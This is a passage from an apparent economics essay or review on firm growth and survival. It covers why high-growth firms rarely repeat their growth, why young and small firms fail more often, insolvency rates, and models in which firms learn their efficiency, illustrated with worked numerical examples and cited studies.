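High-growth firms, usually defined as those that have grown by more than 20% a year for three years, are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that growth is random. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2012; published in 2015 as *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*) examined 432,689 observations of Swedish firms from 1997 to 2008. They found that high-growth firms had declining growth rates in the three years before their fast growth and very rarely repeated it afterward. *What we know about high-growth firms, and what we do not* (Hamilton and Ng, 2025), a review of 159 papers, put the chance of a repeat in the next three years at about 1%. *The dynamics of high-growth firms*, a report by the Swedish government agency Tillväxtanalys, covered much the same period as Daunfeldt and Halvarsson and also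 found that growth over one three-year period tended to reverse in the next.

Fast growth repeats more often over single years. Hamilton and Ng describe a study of Spanish manufacturers in which a quarter of the firms in the fastest-growing tenth stayed there the following year. Chance alone would keep a tenth of them there, but differences in volatility account for some of the excess. If half of all firms have the 40-point standard deviation used above and half have the 16-point one, about 15% of the top tenth will repeat even if all firms have the same average growth, because the volatile firms are more likely to be at the top, and also at the bottom, in any year.

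Published rankings of fast-growing companies can exaggerate how persistent growth is. Waikar (2024), in *Your Company Is on a High-Growth List!*, reports research led by George Foster of Stanford, which found that 30% of listed companies stayed on the lists for a second year and fewer than 10% for a third. The rankings compare current revenue with revenue three or four years earlier, so consecutive lists count some of the same growth twice. A company that quadruples its sales in one year and then stops growing can qualify several times. Foster estimates that if the lists used one year's growth, fewer than 5% of companies would stay on for a second year. Some companies also stop submitting their figures when they expect to drop off, which makes growth look less persistent.

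Researchers have had little success in finding what distinguishes firms that repeatedly grow fast. Hamilton and Ng cite a study of Chinese firms in which none of productivity, profits, investment, innovation or finances explained persistent high growth. Another study found no significant differences between firms that grew fast once and those that kept it up, and suggested that the cause might be "mere luck". Hamilton and Ng do not think high growth is only luck. They suspect that particular outside events, such as a large export order, start and end many episodes, and they want more case studies. They describe one that followed a manufacturer from its founding in 1945 until 1993. The firm had three bursts of hiring, each with a different cause: a new factory, a dedicated sales force that lost money and had to be cut back, and a successful new product.

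A burst of growth can still have lasting effects. Hamilton and Ng report that high-growth firms in New Zealand tended to keep the jobs they had added, even after they stopped growing fast. Moran and colleagues also found signs that a company's yearly growth rates are not fully independent. Sums of two, three or four independent draws from the distribution of yearly growth were less extreme than companies' actual growth over the same number of years. Good or bad spells must therefore sometimes last several years, or some periods must bring unusually large changes in both directions.

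### Differences present at founding

Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021), in *The Nature of Firm Growth*, estimated that most of the differences in growth among American startups came from conditions already present at founding, rather than from later shocks. Using Census records, they compared firms' employment at one age with their employment at later ages. The relationship weakened at first as the gap in years widened, then leveled off. If size depended only on shocks whose effects gradually wear off, the relationship would have kept fading toward zero, so the leveling off suggests that firms were heading for different sizes from the start. The exact split between founding conditions and later shocks depends on their statistical model, because nobody can observe a startup's prospects directly.

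This is compatible with the evidence that growth is hard to predict from one year to the next. Suppose all startups begin with 10 employees, half tend to grow by 2% a year and half by 6% (in logs), and chance adds a shock each year with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference in type accounts for only 1% of the variance in one year's growth, so a researcher with yearly data would hardly notice it. After 20 years, however, a typical slow firm has 15 employees and a typical fast one has 33.

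A firm's type affects its growth in the same direction every year, so the effect accumulates. Over 20 years, type contributes 20², or 400, times as much to the variance of log size as it does to the variance of one year's growth. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so their contribution is only 20 times as large. If some shocks are temporary, such as a one-time large order, they matter even less in the long run.

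| Yearly shocks | Autocorrelation of yearly growth | Share of variance in log size after 20 years due to type |
|---|---|---|
| All permanent | 0.01 | 17% |
| Three quarters of their variance temporary | −0.36 | 43% |
| All temporary | −0.49 | 89% |

In this example, the more strongly growth reverses from year to year, the more a firm's eventual size depends on its type. Negative autocorrelation is therefore weak evidence against lasting differences between firms, though it does count against large ones. If many firms could keep growing by 20% or 30% a year because of something permanent about them, the Swedish high-growth firms would have repeated their growth far more often.

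Differences in growth between types of firm probably shrink with age. A café may reach its natural size of eight employees within two years, while a parts maker takes ten years to reach 200. After that, neither tends to grow, and yearly changes in their size are mostly noise, but the parts maker remains much larger.

These lasting differences support step 1 only if they are differences in how hard firms pursue growth. Conditions at founding include the founder's ambition, but also the product, the market, the location and the money available, and Sterk and colleagues could not separate these with the records they used. The café's owner may want to expand as much as the parts maker's owner does. Hamilton and Ng do cite research in which founders of fast-growing American firms were more determined to grow than founders of slower ones. They also cite case studies in which some owners lost the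 desire to grow after a spell of rapid growth. These owners were satisfied with what they had and did not want to go through the strain again.

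## How the risk of failure changes with age and size

Small firms exit more often than large ones. This may be because growth, or the size it brings, lowers the risk of exit, as in step 3 of the prediction, or because most small firms are also young. Firms get older whether or not they grow, so if age alone explains the difference, a firm that pursues growth is no safer than one of the same age that stays small.

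Official records show that firms face a high risk of failure in their first few years. According to INE (2025), Spain's statistics office, an average of 23.1% of the firms founded in a given year since 2011 disappeared in their first year, 13.2% in their second and 9.0% in their third. The hazard rates, which are shares of the firms still operating at the start of each year, were 23%, 17% and 14%. In *Factory Closures Are Concentrated Among Small and Young Establishments*, Poleg uses government data up to 2025 to show that young American manufacturing establishments close about 3.9 times as often as those at least ten years old.

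Scholz and Weißbach (2024), in *Left-truncated discrete lifespans*, assume for simplicity that a firm's chance of closing does not depend on its age. Using data on 1.4 million German enterprises, they estimate a life expectancy of ten years, which implies a 10% risk of closing each year. At that rate, 59% of new firms would last five years. In Spain, only 41.9% of firms founded in 2018 lasted that long.

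### Why new organizations die more often

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called this early danger the liability of newness in his essay *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965). He gave four reasons for it:

1. People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles, often with nobody there to teach them.
2. They have to work out what those roles are, who answers to whom and what earns a reward. This takes time and causes conflict.
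3. They have to rely on strangers, whom they have less reason to trust than long-standing colleagues.
4. The organization has no regular customers, so it has to win them from competitors they already know.

Only the fourth reason concerns the market. A new restaurant with excellent food could still fail because its cooks and waiters have not yet learned to work together.

In *The Liability of Newness* (1983), John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested whether organizations become less likely to die as they age, using records of American labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspapers. In all three groups the death rate fell with age, even after they controlled for size. The pattern differed between organizations that dissolved and those that merged into others.

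Hannan and Freeman later added an explanation based on reliability (summarized in Singh and Lumsden's 1990 *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*). In their theory, modern societies favor organizations that perform consistently and can account for what they do. Both abilities depend on settled routines, which take years to develop. The same routines make an organization harder to change, so the theory implies that older organizations survive better partly because they are more rigid.

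Singh and Lumsden judged that most of the evidence supported the liability of newness, but noted that the effect of age varied between types of organization and could change when researchers controlled for other characteristics.

### Adolescence and the starting date

Some studies found that the risk of failure rises for a while before it falls. In *Organizational Mortality* (1990), Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler found this pattern among firms registered in Munich and called it the liability of adolescence. A new firm usually starts with some money, and its owners need time to judge whether it is working, so few firms close in the first months, even if they are doing badly.

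Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal argued more generally in *Honeymoons and the Liability of Adolescence* (1991) that many relationships, such as that between a company and its auditor, begin with a stock of goodwill, trust or money. This stock helps them survive early disappointments, and the larger it is, the longer this honeymoon period lasts.

Whether a honeymoon appears in the data depends on when the researcher starts tracking firms. Most studies start when a firm enters a public register. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, started when the founders began working on the business. They used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 for people trying to start a business, then interviewed those people every year until 2011.

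Among the 1,030 ventures that Yang and Aldrich studied, the hazard rate was highest at the start, at 3.1% a month, and had fallen to 1.5% by the fortieth month. If the initial rate had lasted a full year, 31% of the ventures would have ended. Brüderl and Schüssler found a peak of 1.8% a month in Munich, equivalent to about 20% a year. When Yang and Aldrich compare the two studies, they give their own peak as 2.6%, which is still well above the Munich figure.

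Many of these early exits were abandoned plans. Someone who spends three months preparing to open a bakery and then gives up has ended a venture but has not closed a registered firm. The two findings are therefore compatible. Ventures that reach the register have already survived a high-risk period and have usually gained some money and customers.

However, not every business register shows a honeymoon period of low closure rates after opening. Knaup found that American establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 had their largest loss in the first six months, when 13% closed, or about 2.3% a month.

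Yang and Aldrich also found that what founders did after starting mattered more than what they started with. Ventures were more likely to survive if their founders kept raising money, developed routines and made the business known to outsiders. These findings held after controlling for whether the venture had revenue or made a profit. Founders invested an average of about $33,000 in the first year and $62,000 afterward. But founders can often tell that a venture is promising before it earns anything, and so put more money and work into it. Some of the apparent benefit of their efforts may therefore reflect the venture's better prospects.

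### Failure as a random walk

Newness and adolescence can both come from the same simple process. In *Random Walks and Organizational Mortality* (1991), Levinthal proposed that a firm has a stock of organizational capital, meaning the money, goodwill and connections that stand between it and failure. Each year, the stock changes according to

capital this year = capital last year + performance + shock.

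Gaël Le Mens, Michael Hannan and László Pólos developed a model in *Founding Conditions, Learning, and Organizational Life Chances* (2011) to explain why studies had found such different effects of age on failure. Each year, a firm's capital changes by its performance, which is its average yearly gain or loss, plus a random shock with a mean of zero. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

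Suppose that performance is zero for every firm, and that the yearly shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and arrive continuously through the year. The table shows the hazard rate for firms that start with little capital and for firms that start with more.

| Year | Hazard rate, starting capital 1 | Hazard rate, starting capital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | under 0.1% |
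| 2 | 23.8% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Firms with a starting capital of 1 show a liability of newness, while those with a starting capital of 5 show a liability of adolescence, in which the risk of failure peaks in the tenth year. The process is the same in both cases, but firms with more capital need a longer run of bad luck before they can fail.

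*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* explains why the hazard rate eventually falls. Firms' capital levels diverge over time, and firms whose capital drifts down to zero disappear. The survivors are mostly firms whose capital has drifted well above zero, so they are unlikely to fail in the following year.

No firm in this example gets better at its business. If failed firms count as having zero capital, the group's average capital never changes. After ten years, only about 25% of the firms that started with a capital of 1 are still operating, so the survivors must average about 4. A researcher who studied only the survivors might mistake their luck for skill they had learned in managing money or winning customers.

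If performance is zero or negative, every firm eventually fails. If it is positive, some firms build up so much capital that they never do. Write m for performance, k for starting capital and s² for the variance of the shocks. The probability that a firm ever fails is then

exp(−2mk/s²).

The formula follows from the fact that the average of exp(−2mK/s²) across firms, where K is a firm's current capital, stays constant over time. This quantity falls as capital grows and rises as capital shrinks, and with normal shocks the two effects exactly balance on average. Every firm starts with capital k, so the average starts at exp(−2mk/s²). In the long run, each firm has either failed, so that K = 0 and the quantity is 1, or accumulated so much capital that the quantity is close to 0. The long-run average is therefore the share of firms that have failed, and this share must equal exp(−2mk/s²).

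With performance m = 0.1 and a standard deviation of shocks s = 1, a firm that starts with a capital of 5 has a 37% chance of failing at some point. With a capital of 10, the chance is 14%. Doubling performance to 0.2 would reduce the risk as much as doubling the starting capital. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 would raise the risk for a firm with a capital of 5 from 37% to 78%.

### Why some old organizations fail more

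In the examples so far, a firm's performance never changes. If performance declines with age, the risk of failure can rise again among old firms. Suppose a firm starts with a capital of 1 and at first gains 1 a year, but this gain shrinks steadily by 0.1 a year. Without shocks, its capital would climb to 6 by the tenth year, fall back to 1 by the twentieth and run out in the twenty-first. With shocks of the same size as before, about one in ten such firms fail in the first year because they have so little capital then. The risk is then low for many years and rises steeply toward the end.

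In *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die* (1994), David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan studied credit unions in New York City from 1914 to 1990. They found that older credit unions were more likely to fail than younger ones of the same size. Older organizations may become obsolete because they were built for the conditions of their founding years, and settled routines make them slow to adapt when technology or customers' tastes change. They may also accumulate rules and internal bargains that make them less efficient.

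There is also a statistical reason why a study that compares organizations of equal size can find that risk rises with age, even if aging itself does no harm. If a five-year-old and a fifty-year-old credit union have the same number of members, the older one has usually grown much more slowly. Its age is then a sign of weak performance, which may be what makes it likely to fail.

### Hidden differences between firms

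A group's hazard rate can also fall because its weaker firms leave sooner, and over many years the fall can be steep. Suppose that half of all new firms have a 20% chance of exit every year and the other half have a 4% chance. The group's hazard rate would fall from 12% in the first year to about 6% in the eleventh, even though no firm's own chance of exit had changed.

| Years since founding | Share of survivors with a 20% hazard rate | Average hazard rate in the next year |
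|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 29% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 14% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 3% | 4.4% |

Age seems to protect firms here, but it does nothing for any of them.

Researchers can try to correct for hidden differences among firms by assuming a distribution for them and estimating their effect. Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan did this and still found that death rates fell with age. His result depends on the assumed distribution, but it is some evidence that sorting is not the whole explanation. Sorting alone also cannot explain a liability of adolescence, because when firms have different but constant hazard rates, the average rate among survivors always falls with age.

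A falling hazard rate could arise because the survivors were lucky or because they were better firms from the start. The difference matters for the prediction because competition has favored a lasting trait only in the second case. Even then, the trait could be ambition, but it could equally be a good location or low costs.

The state of the economy can also obscure the effect of age. Audretsch (1991), in *New-Firm Survival and the Technological Regime*, followed 11,154 American manufacturing firms founded in 1976. About 23% exited in the first two years and 19% of the remainder in the next two. The rate then jumped to 28% between 1980 and 1982, before falling to 18% and finally 5%. The jump could reflect a delayed peak in risk as firms age, or the recession that the United States was in for much of those two years. Because all the firms were founded in the same year, the effects of age and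 calendar year cannot be separated.

Levinthal's model leaves out such episodes because it gives each firm its own independent shocks. In *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data*, Pijpers and Diemer (2026) found that Dutch bankruptcies between 2009 and 2024 came in bursts. After a quiet period, firms in the same sector would go bankrupt on several court days in a row. Differences between sectors explained most of the variation, but links between sectors also contributed. The formula still gives each firm's own risk if bad years hit many firms together but do not tend to follow one another. If they come in runs, it understates the risk, because a firm has less chance to rebuild its capital between shocks.

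### The liability of smallness

Size is strongly associated with survival even in studies that take age into account. Audretsch reports that Evans found survival clearly rose with firm size in 81 of 100 American manufacturing industries. Singh and Lumsden found strong support for a liability of smallness, with few exceptions.

INE's figures for 2023 show how large the differences can be.

| Employees | New firms as a share of all firms | Exit rate |
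|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 5 to 9 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 or more | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Age explains part of this gap, because new firms are much more common in the smaller size classes. On average, 45.3% of new Spanish firms disappear within three years. If that holds for firms without employees, if they enter at a steady rate, and if few change size class, these early exits account for roughly 5.8 percentage points of the 10.2% exit rate. The older firms without employees would then exit at a rate of about 6%, still ten times the rate for firms with ten or more employees.

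The figures probably exaggerate how much size protects a firm, for three reasons. First, a business without employees often ends when its owner retires or takes a job, whereas a larger one is easier to sell or hand on. Second, a failing firm may lay off most of its staff before it closes, and so be counted as a small firm. Third, Spain uses the European method, which according to Eurostat leaves out firms that close solely because of a merger, break-up or restructuring.

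There are nonetheless good reasons to expect larger firms to last longer. The simplest is that they usually have more capital to absorb losses, but their losses are also larger. If capital, performance and the standard deviation of the shocks all grow in proportion to a firm's size, the value of 2mk/s² in the ruin formula stays the same, and a large firm is as likely to fail as a small one. Larger firms are safer only if their shocks grow more slowly with size than their capital does.

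As the previous section described, the volatility of growth rates is proportional to firm size raised to the power −0.2, which suggests that shocks grow more slowly than firm size. If shocks to capital follow the same rule, 2mk/s² is about 6.3 times as high for a firm 100 times as large. When the small firm's chance of failure is 37%, the large firm's is 0.2%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule describes sales rather than capital and the largest companies are more volatile than it predicts.

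Large firms can also spread their risks over several sites. If each shop has an independent 10% chance of closing in a given year, a firm with one shop has a 10% chance of losing its entire business that year, while a firm with three has a one in a thousand chance. In practice the protection is weaker, because the parts of a firm are not independent, and the debts of one shop can force the others to close.

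Small firms are also more likely to fail because their costs are higher. Suppose a small furniture maker produces chairs for $50 each, while a firm large enough to reach the lowest cost per chair produces them for $40. If the market price is $45, the small firm loses $5 on every chair and must expand or close. If weak competition keeps the price at $55, it can survive without growing. As this reasoning implies, Audretsch found in a comparison of 295 manufacturing industries that new firms were less likely to survive where large-scale production had big cost advantages or required a lot of equipment. New firms in concentrated industries, where a few companies make most of the sales, were more likely to survive at first, but concentration had no effect on their survival in the long run.

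Once a firm reaches the efficient scale, further growth no longer protects it by lowering its unit costs. Growth up to that point is in the owners' interest, so it is not growth-seeking in the sense used here. A furniture maker that keeps expanding after its unit costs stop falling may still gain from having more capital or more sites.

Singh and Lumsden list several other disadvantages of small organizations, drawn from work by Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster. Small organizations have more trouble raising capital, so a temporary loss that a large firm could cover with a loan may force them to close. Regulations burden them more heavily, and they cannot offer employees the same job security or chances of promotion. American tax law at the time also encouraged owners of small firms to sell to large ones, but this helps to explain mergers rather than failures. Governments sometimes rescue large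 firms, so size also protects firms for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

### Exit and insolvency

The pattern is very different for insolvency, the formal procedure for companies that cannot pay their debts. Most closures do not involve insolvency. Yanatma (2025) reports that 8.5% of enterprises in the European Union closed in 2023, and the ONS, Britain's statistics office, puts the British rate at 9.8% in 2024. Tuersley (2026) reports in *Business Insolvency Demography 2015 to 2025* that only 1.16% of businesses in England and Wales became insolvent in 2025. The comparison is approximate because the insolvency rate covers only businesses registered as companies.

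| Businesses in England and Wales, 2025 | Insolvency rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 employees | 0.82% |
| 20 to 49 employees | 2.69% |
| 50 to 249 employees | 2.20% |
| Less than 2 years old | 0.37% |
| 4 to 7 years old | 1.69% |
| 7 to 10 years old | 1.70% |

Insolvency was least common among the smallest and youngest businesses, which exit most often. The age figures look like a long adolescence, in which the risk of insolvency stays low for years before it rises. One explanation, from Levinthal's model, is that a business can survive for years on its starting capital. It also takes time for a business to build up large debts and for its creditors to lose patience. Businesses now seven to ten years old also went through the pandemic and the sharp rise in insolvencies that followed, so their high insolvency rate may partly reflect the period rather than their age.

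The smallest businesses have a low bankruptcy rate partly because insolvency statistics miss many of their failures. Pijpers and Diemer point out that a struggling firm can stop operating without declaring bankruptcy, for example to avoid legal costs. This is easier for a self-employed decorator with a van and no loans than for a manufacturer with 30 employees, a lease and unpaid suppliers.

They also overstate the number of larger businesses that disappear. Tuersley counts a business as insolvent if any of its companies is, and larger businesses are more likely to consist of several companies. Administration, a procedure that aims to rescue the company if possible, accounted for 40% of insolvent businesses with 100 or more employees, compared with 6% of all insolvent businesses.

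Even with these qualifications, the figures suggest that growth can expose a firm to new risks. A business that grows from one employee to 30 joins a group of firms that close much less often but become insolvent about three times as often. It usually has more capital than before, but it also has wages, rent and loan payments to meet, and its owner can no longer simply stop trading when business is bad.

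## Models in which firms learn how efficient they are

Large firms may survive better than small ones only because whatever made them grow also keeps them in business. In the model in Jovanovic's *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (1982), firms differ in efficiency, but when they open, none knows how efficient it is. As they find out, the efficient firms expand and last, while the inefficient ones shrink and close.

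In these models, firms learn by operating, at no extra cost. *Empirical Implications of Alternative Models of Firm Dynamics* (Pakes and Ericson, 1989) compares this to a shop owner learning from sales whether the neighborhood will support the shop and at what size.

### How a firm updates its estimate

Each firm has a fixed efficiency, θ (theta). At entry its owners know only the average efficiency of new firms and how widely it varies. Each year they see a result that combines efficiency with luck:

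result = θ + noise.

If both parts follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the best estimate of θ after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − old estimate), where w = V/(V + N).

Here V is the variance of the owners' uncertainty about θ before they see the result, and N is the variance of the noise. Seeing the result reduces V to (1 − w)V.

Suppose new firms have an average efficiency of 10 with a variance of 1, and the noise in each year's result has a variance of 4. The first year's result gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, so a result of 13 raises the estimate from 10 to 10.6. The variance of the estimate falls to 0.8, which gives the second year's result a weight of 0.8/4.8, or 0.17. In year n the weight is 1/(n + 4). After sixteen years, a new result gets a weight of 1/21, or about 0.05, and a result of 13 would raise an estimate of 10 to 10.14.

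Firms choose their size based on how efficient they estimate they are. If size doubles with each extra point of estimated efficiency, a result one standard deviation better or worse than expected has the following effects.

| Year | Weight on the result | Change in estimate | Change in size, good year | Change in size, bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | ±0.45 | +36% | −27% |
| 2 | 0.17 | ±0.37 | +29% | −22% |
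| 5 | 0.11 | ±0.24 | +18% | −15% |
| 10 | 0.07 | ±0.15 | +11% | −10% |
| 17 | 0.05 | ±0.10 | +7% | −7% |

Young firms grow and shrink more because they have more to learn. They also grow faster on average. In the first year, a 36% gain and a 27% loss average to a gain of about 5%, while in the seventeenth year the average is close to zero.

### Who closes and who grows

A firm closes when its estimate of its efficiency falls so low that its owners would do better to close it than keep it open. Suppose that threshold is 9.7. About 25% of new firms fall below it in their first year, and the survivors grow by an average of 17%, partly because the average excludes the firms whose estimates fell most. Among firms that still have an estimate of 10 after sixteen years, only about one in a thousand closes in the following year, and the survivors grow by less than 1%.

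The example reproduces the "up or out" pattern that Haltiwanger and colleagues found among young American firms. In it, larger firms are also less likely to close than smaller firms of the same age. In the second year, a firm with an estimate of 10 has a 21% chance of closing. A firm with an estimate of 11 is twice as large and has almost no chance of closing, because one bad year cannot lower its estimate enough to make it close.

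In this model, a firm's efficiency persists but its growth does not. If owners had reason to expect a higher estimate of their firm's efficiency next year, they would raise their estimate now. Among firms of the same age, growth in one year is therefore a poor predictor of growth in the next, apart from the effects of exit. Swedish high-growth firms did not repeat their growth, but this is compatible with large, permanent differences between firms.

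For simplicity, the example keeps the cutoff at 9.7. A young firm has more reason than an older one to continue after a bad year, because later results could still show that it is efficient. This can delay exit so much that the hazard rate no longer falls steadily with age, as Pakes and Ericson showed with a case much like the following one.

Suppose half of all new shops sell something nobody wants and never succeed. The other half have a 50% chance each year of a success that proves they are good. After one year without success, the chance that a shop is good falls from 50% to 33%. It falls to 20% after two years and 11% after three. If owners give up when the chance drops below 15%, no shop closes in the first two years, 56% close at the end of the third, and none closes after that. This produces a liability of adolescence like the one Brüderl and Schüssler found in Munich.

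In this example, all the survivors are good shops, compared with half of the entrants, but one in eight good shops has closed because of bad luck. Pakes and Ericson proved that with passive learning of this kind, the mix of surviving firms improves or stays the same as they age. But without further assumptions, the hazard rate and the variability of growth need not fall with age.

### Efficiency that changes

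Learning about a fixed efficiency cannot explain why firms keep entering and leaving mature industries, because in Jovanovic's model entry and exit eventually stop. Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, cites evidence that over 40% of manufacturing firms disappear within five years and new ones take their place.

In Hopenhayn's own model, a firm knows its current efficiency rather than having to learn it, but its efficiency next year is partly random. It must pay a fixed cost every year, and it leaves when its efficiency falls below a cutoff. New firms pay to enter and then discover their starting efficiency. An industry can settle into a steady state in which the number of firms of each size stays the same, although individual firms continually grow, shrink and leave.

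Early advantages fade in such a model. Suppose a firm keeps 90% of any lead over the average from one year to the next, before the new random change is added. Ignoring exit, a two-point lead shrinks on average to 0.9 points after eight years and 0.2 after twenty.

Under Hopenhayn's assumptions, older firms are less likely to exit because they are on average more efficient, and therefore larger. Among firms of the same size, age does not affect the chance of exit. This fits poorly with Haltiwanger and colleagues' finding that young firms exit more often than older ones of similar size. Hopenhayn suggests that adding temporary production shocks to the model could make age matter, because current size would then be an imperfect guide to lasting efficiency.

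The cutoff also depends on the cost of entering the industry. When entry costs more, fewer rivals arrive and less efficient firms can stay in business. A low exit rate may therefore reflect weak competition rather than strong firms.

*Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (Ericson and Pakes, 1995) models firms that invest in research and exploration to raise their own profitability. The investments may fail, and rivals' progress can make a successful product obsolete. In the simple version that Ericson and Pakes later tested, every firm eventually closes. A new firm starts with little more than an idea and almost no profit, and it grows if its investments succeed. At some point further improvement is no longer worth the cost, so the firm stops investing and rivals gradually catch up.

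Doraszelski and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Foundations of Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, found that the original model may have no equilibrium unless firms can randomize their decisions to enter or leave. They fixed this by assuming that each firm would receive a randomly drawn amount on closing, known only to that firm.

Effort leads to growth in this model, as step 2 of the prediction requires. But firms invest to become more profitable, not bigger, and they stop when the cost exceeds the gain. A firm that invested past that point to get bigger would be growth-seeking, and the model includes no reward for doing so.

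### Retailers and manufacturers in Wisconsin

All of these models predict that larger firms exit less often, so that pattern cannot show which model is right. Theories that don't involve learning predict it too. For example, *Firm Dynamics in the Aggregate Economy* (Rossi-Hansberg and Wright, 2005) shows how the way industries build up specialized skills can make growth and exit rates fall with firm size.

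Pakes and Ericson therefore looked for a prediction that differs between passive learning, as in Jovanovic's model, and active exploration, as in their own. If a firm's efficiency is fixed, its first-year results always help in estimating it. In the numerical example, someone who knew only the results from years 1 and 7 should give each a weight of one sixth. If efficiency changes over time, the older result gradually becomes useless.

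They test whether first-year size helps predict later size among firms that were the same size in recent years. The test relies on size partly reflecting each year's luck. If size in the numerical example depended only on the owners' running estimate, recent size would already reflect everything the owners learned in the first year.

They applied the test to Wisconsin's unemployment insurance records from 1978 to 1986, leaving out firms that changed owners or legal status.

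| | Retail | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| New firms in 1979 | 1,180 | 327 |
| Still operating at age eight | 464 | 154 |
| Average employees in first year | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Average employees at age eight | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| Average employees, all firms in 1978 | 14.0 | 73.8 |

Pakes and Ericson found that among retailers of the same size at age seven, first-year size helped to predict size at age eight. It remained statistically significant when they controlled for size over the preceding four years, but not when they controlled for five years.

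Pakes and Ericson combined the manufacturing firms born in 1979 and 1980, 353 of which reached age seven. Once they accounted for a firm's size at age six, its first-year size did not help predict its size at age seven. Sizes at ages four and five did help, so the test could detect some influence of past size. They concluded that passive learning fitted retailing and active exploration fitted manufacturing. The journal version (Pakes and Ericson, 1998) has the same conclusion.

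The split makes intuitive sense because a shop's success depends heavily on its location, which seldom changes, while a manufacturer can keep redesigning its products. Pinto, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, found a related difference among Portuguese firms that opened in 1988. Manufacturers learned less about their efficiency at first than service firms did, and changing size was more expensive for them. But the Wisconsin evidence comes from one state and a few hundred survivors in each sector, and other data suggest that the past can matter in manufacturing too.

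Dunne, Klimek and Roberts (2003), in *Entrant Experience and Plant Exit*, studied seven American manufacturing industries, including milk, baked goods and ready-mixed concrete, between 1963 and 1997. They compared plants by how much experience their owners had when the plants entered a local market. New plants owned by experienced firms were the least likely to leave the market, even after they controlled for the plants' current productivity and size and for market conditions. This contradicts models in which only a firm's present state matters. But an experienced parent company may also help a plant with money, customers or advice that the data do not record, so the result does not prove that Jovanovic was right.

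### Efficiency as a common cause

Efficiency makes firms larger and more likely to survive, whether they learn how efficient they are, receive their efficiency at random or invest in it. Size and survival would therefore be correlated even if size itself offered no protection.

Suppose two furniture makers each pay $40,000 a year per worker and have other costs of $340,000. Revenue rises with the square root of the number of workers, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. With the same workforce, the efficient firm earns two thirds more revenue than the inefficient one. The most profitable size is 25 workers for the efficient firm and 9 for the inefficient one.

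| Firm | Workers | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient, at its best size | 9 | $720,000 | $360,000 | $20,000 |
| Inefficient, after expanding | 25 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | −$140,000 |
| Efficient, at its best size | 25 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $660,000 |
| Efficient, kept small | 9 | $1,200,000 | $360,000 | $500,000 |

If each firm chooses its best size, the large one is much safer than the small one. But expanding the inefficient firm to 25 workers would turn its small profit into a loss, and the efficient firm would be safe even with 9 workers. An owner who expanded because he noticed that large firms survive would be more likely to fail.

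In such an industry, step 3 of the prediction is false. Growth-seeking firms exit more often than equally efficient firms that stop growing at their best size. They could still gain a larger share of employment, but only while they could cover their losses.

These models leave out most of the ways size could protect a firm, such as easier access to loans or, as in the random-walk model of organizational capital, a larger reserve against bad luck. They therefore do not show that size never protects a firm.

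### Separating efficiency from size

Dunne, Klimek and Roberts found that larger firms were less likely to exit than smaller firms with the same productivity, and that more productive firms were less likely to exit than less productive firms of the same size. Size itself could protect firms, but Jovanovic's model can produce the same pattern without such an effect. In the numerical example, leaving exit aside, a single year's result accounts for 20% of the differences in efficiency between firms, while the owners' estimate after sixteen years accounts for 80%. If size follows that estimate, it is a much better measure of efficiency than one year's productivity, and it will predict survival even if it has no effect of its own.

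Better evidence would come from firms that grew for reasons unrelated to their efficiency. Suppose a city awards cleaning contracts to qualified companies by lottery. If size itself protects firms, the winners should close less often than the losers, even after the contracts end. If only efficiency matters, any advantage should disappear once the winners have spent the profits. Because a contract brings in money as well as work, the ideal comparison would also include companies given a cash grant equal to the contract's profit.

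There is some reason to doubt that new businesses are small because they are inefficient, in the sense of having high production costs. *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2016) studied American plants that make simple products such as bread, concrete, cardboard boxes and ice. Plants less than five years old were about 2% more efficient than plants at least fifteen years old, but they lacked customers. At the same price, a new plant would sell only 41% as much as an old one, while a plant aged five to nine would sell 62% as much and one aged ten to fourteen 68%.

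Jovanovic's model can accommodate part of this if θ stands for a firm's overall profitability, including how much people like its product. Its owners would then learn about demand rather than costs. But Foster and colleagues estimate that demand grows mainly because of what plants do, and much less because of the passage of time. A plant that sells more today, for example by charging less, has more customers tomorrow. Demand is then partly a result of earlier growth rather than a fixed trait that the firm discovers. The models also imply a closer link between productivity and later growth than researchers usually find.

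One way size could protect a firm is through its customer base. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* (2026) develops a theory in which firms have fixed costs and customers are slow to switch, so early differences between firms can last. Suppose two equally efficient gyms each have fixed costs of $50,000 a year and earn $100 per member before those costs. The gym with 800 members makes $30,000, while the one with 300 loses $20,000. Unlike the inefficient furniture maker, the smaller gym could save itself by growing, if it could afford to attract another 200 members before its money ran out. Its owners would want it to try, so this growth would not count as growth-seeking.

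## Whether fast growth protects a firm or endangers it

New firms that grow are much more likely to survive than those that don't. In a 1989 study of American firms, quoted by Coad and colleagues, Phillips and Kirchhoff found that 39.8% of new small firms survived for six years. The survival rate was 65.0% for firms that added just one employee and 77.5% for those that grew most. This seems to support step 3 of the prediction, that growth lowers the risk of exit.

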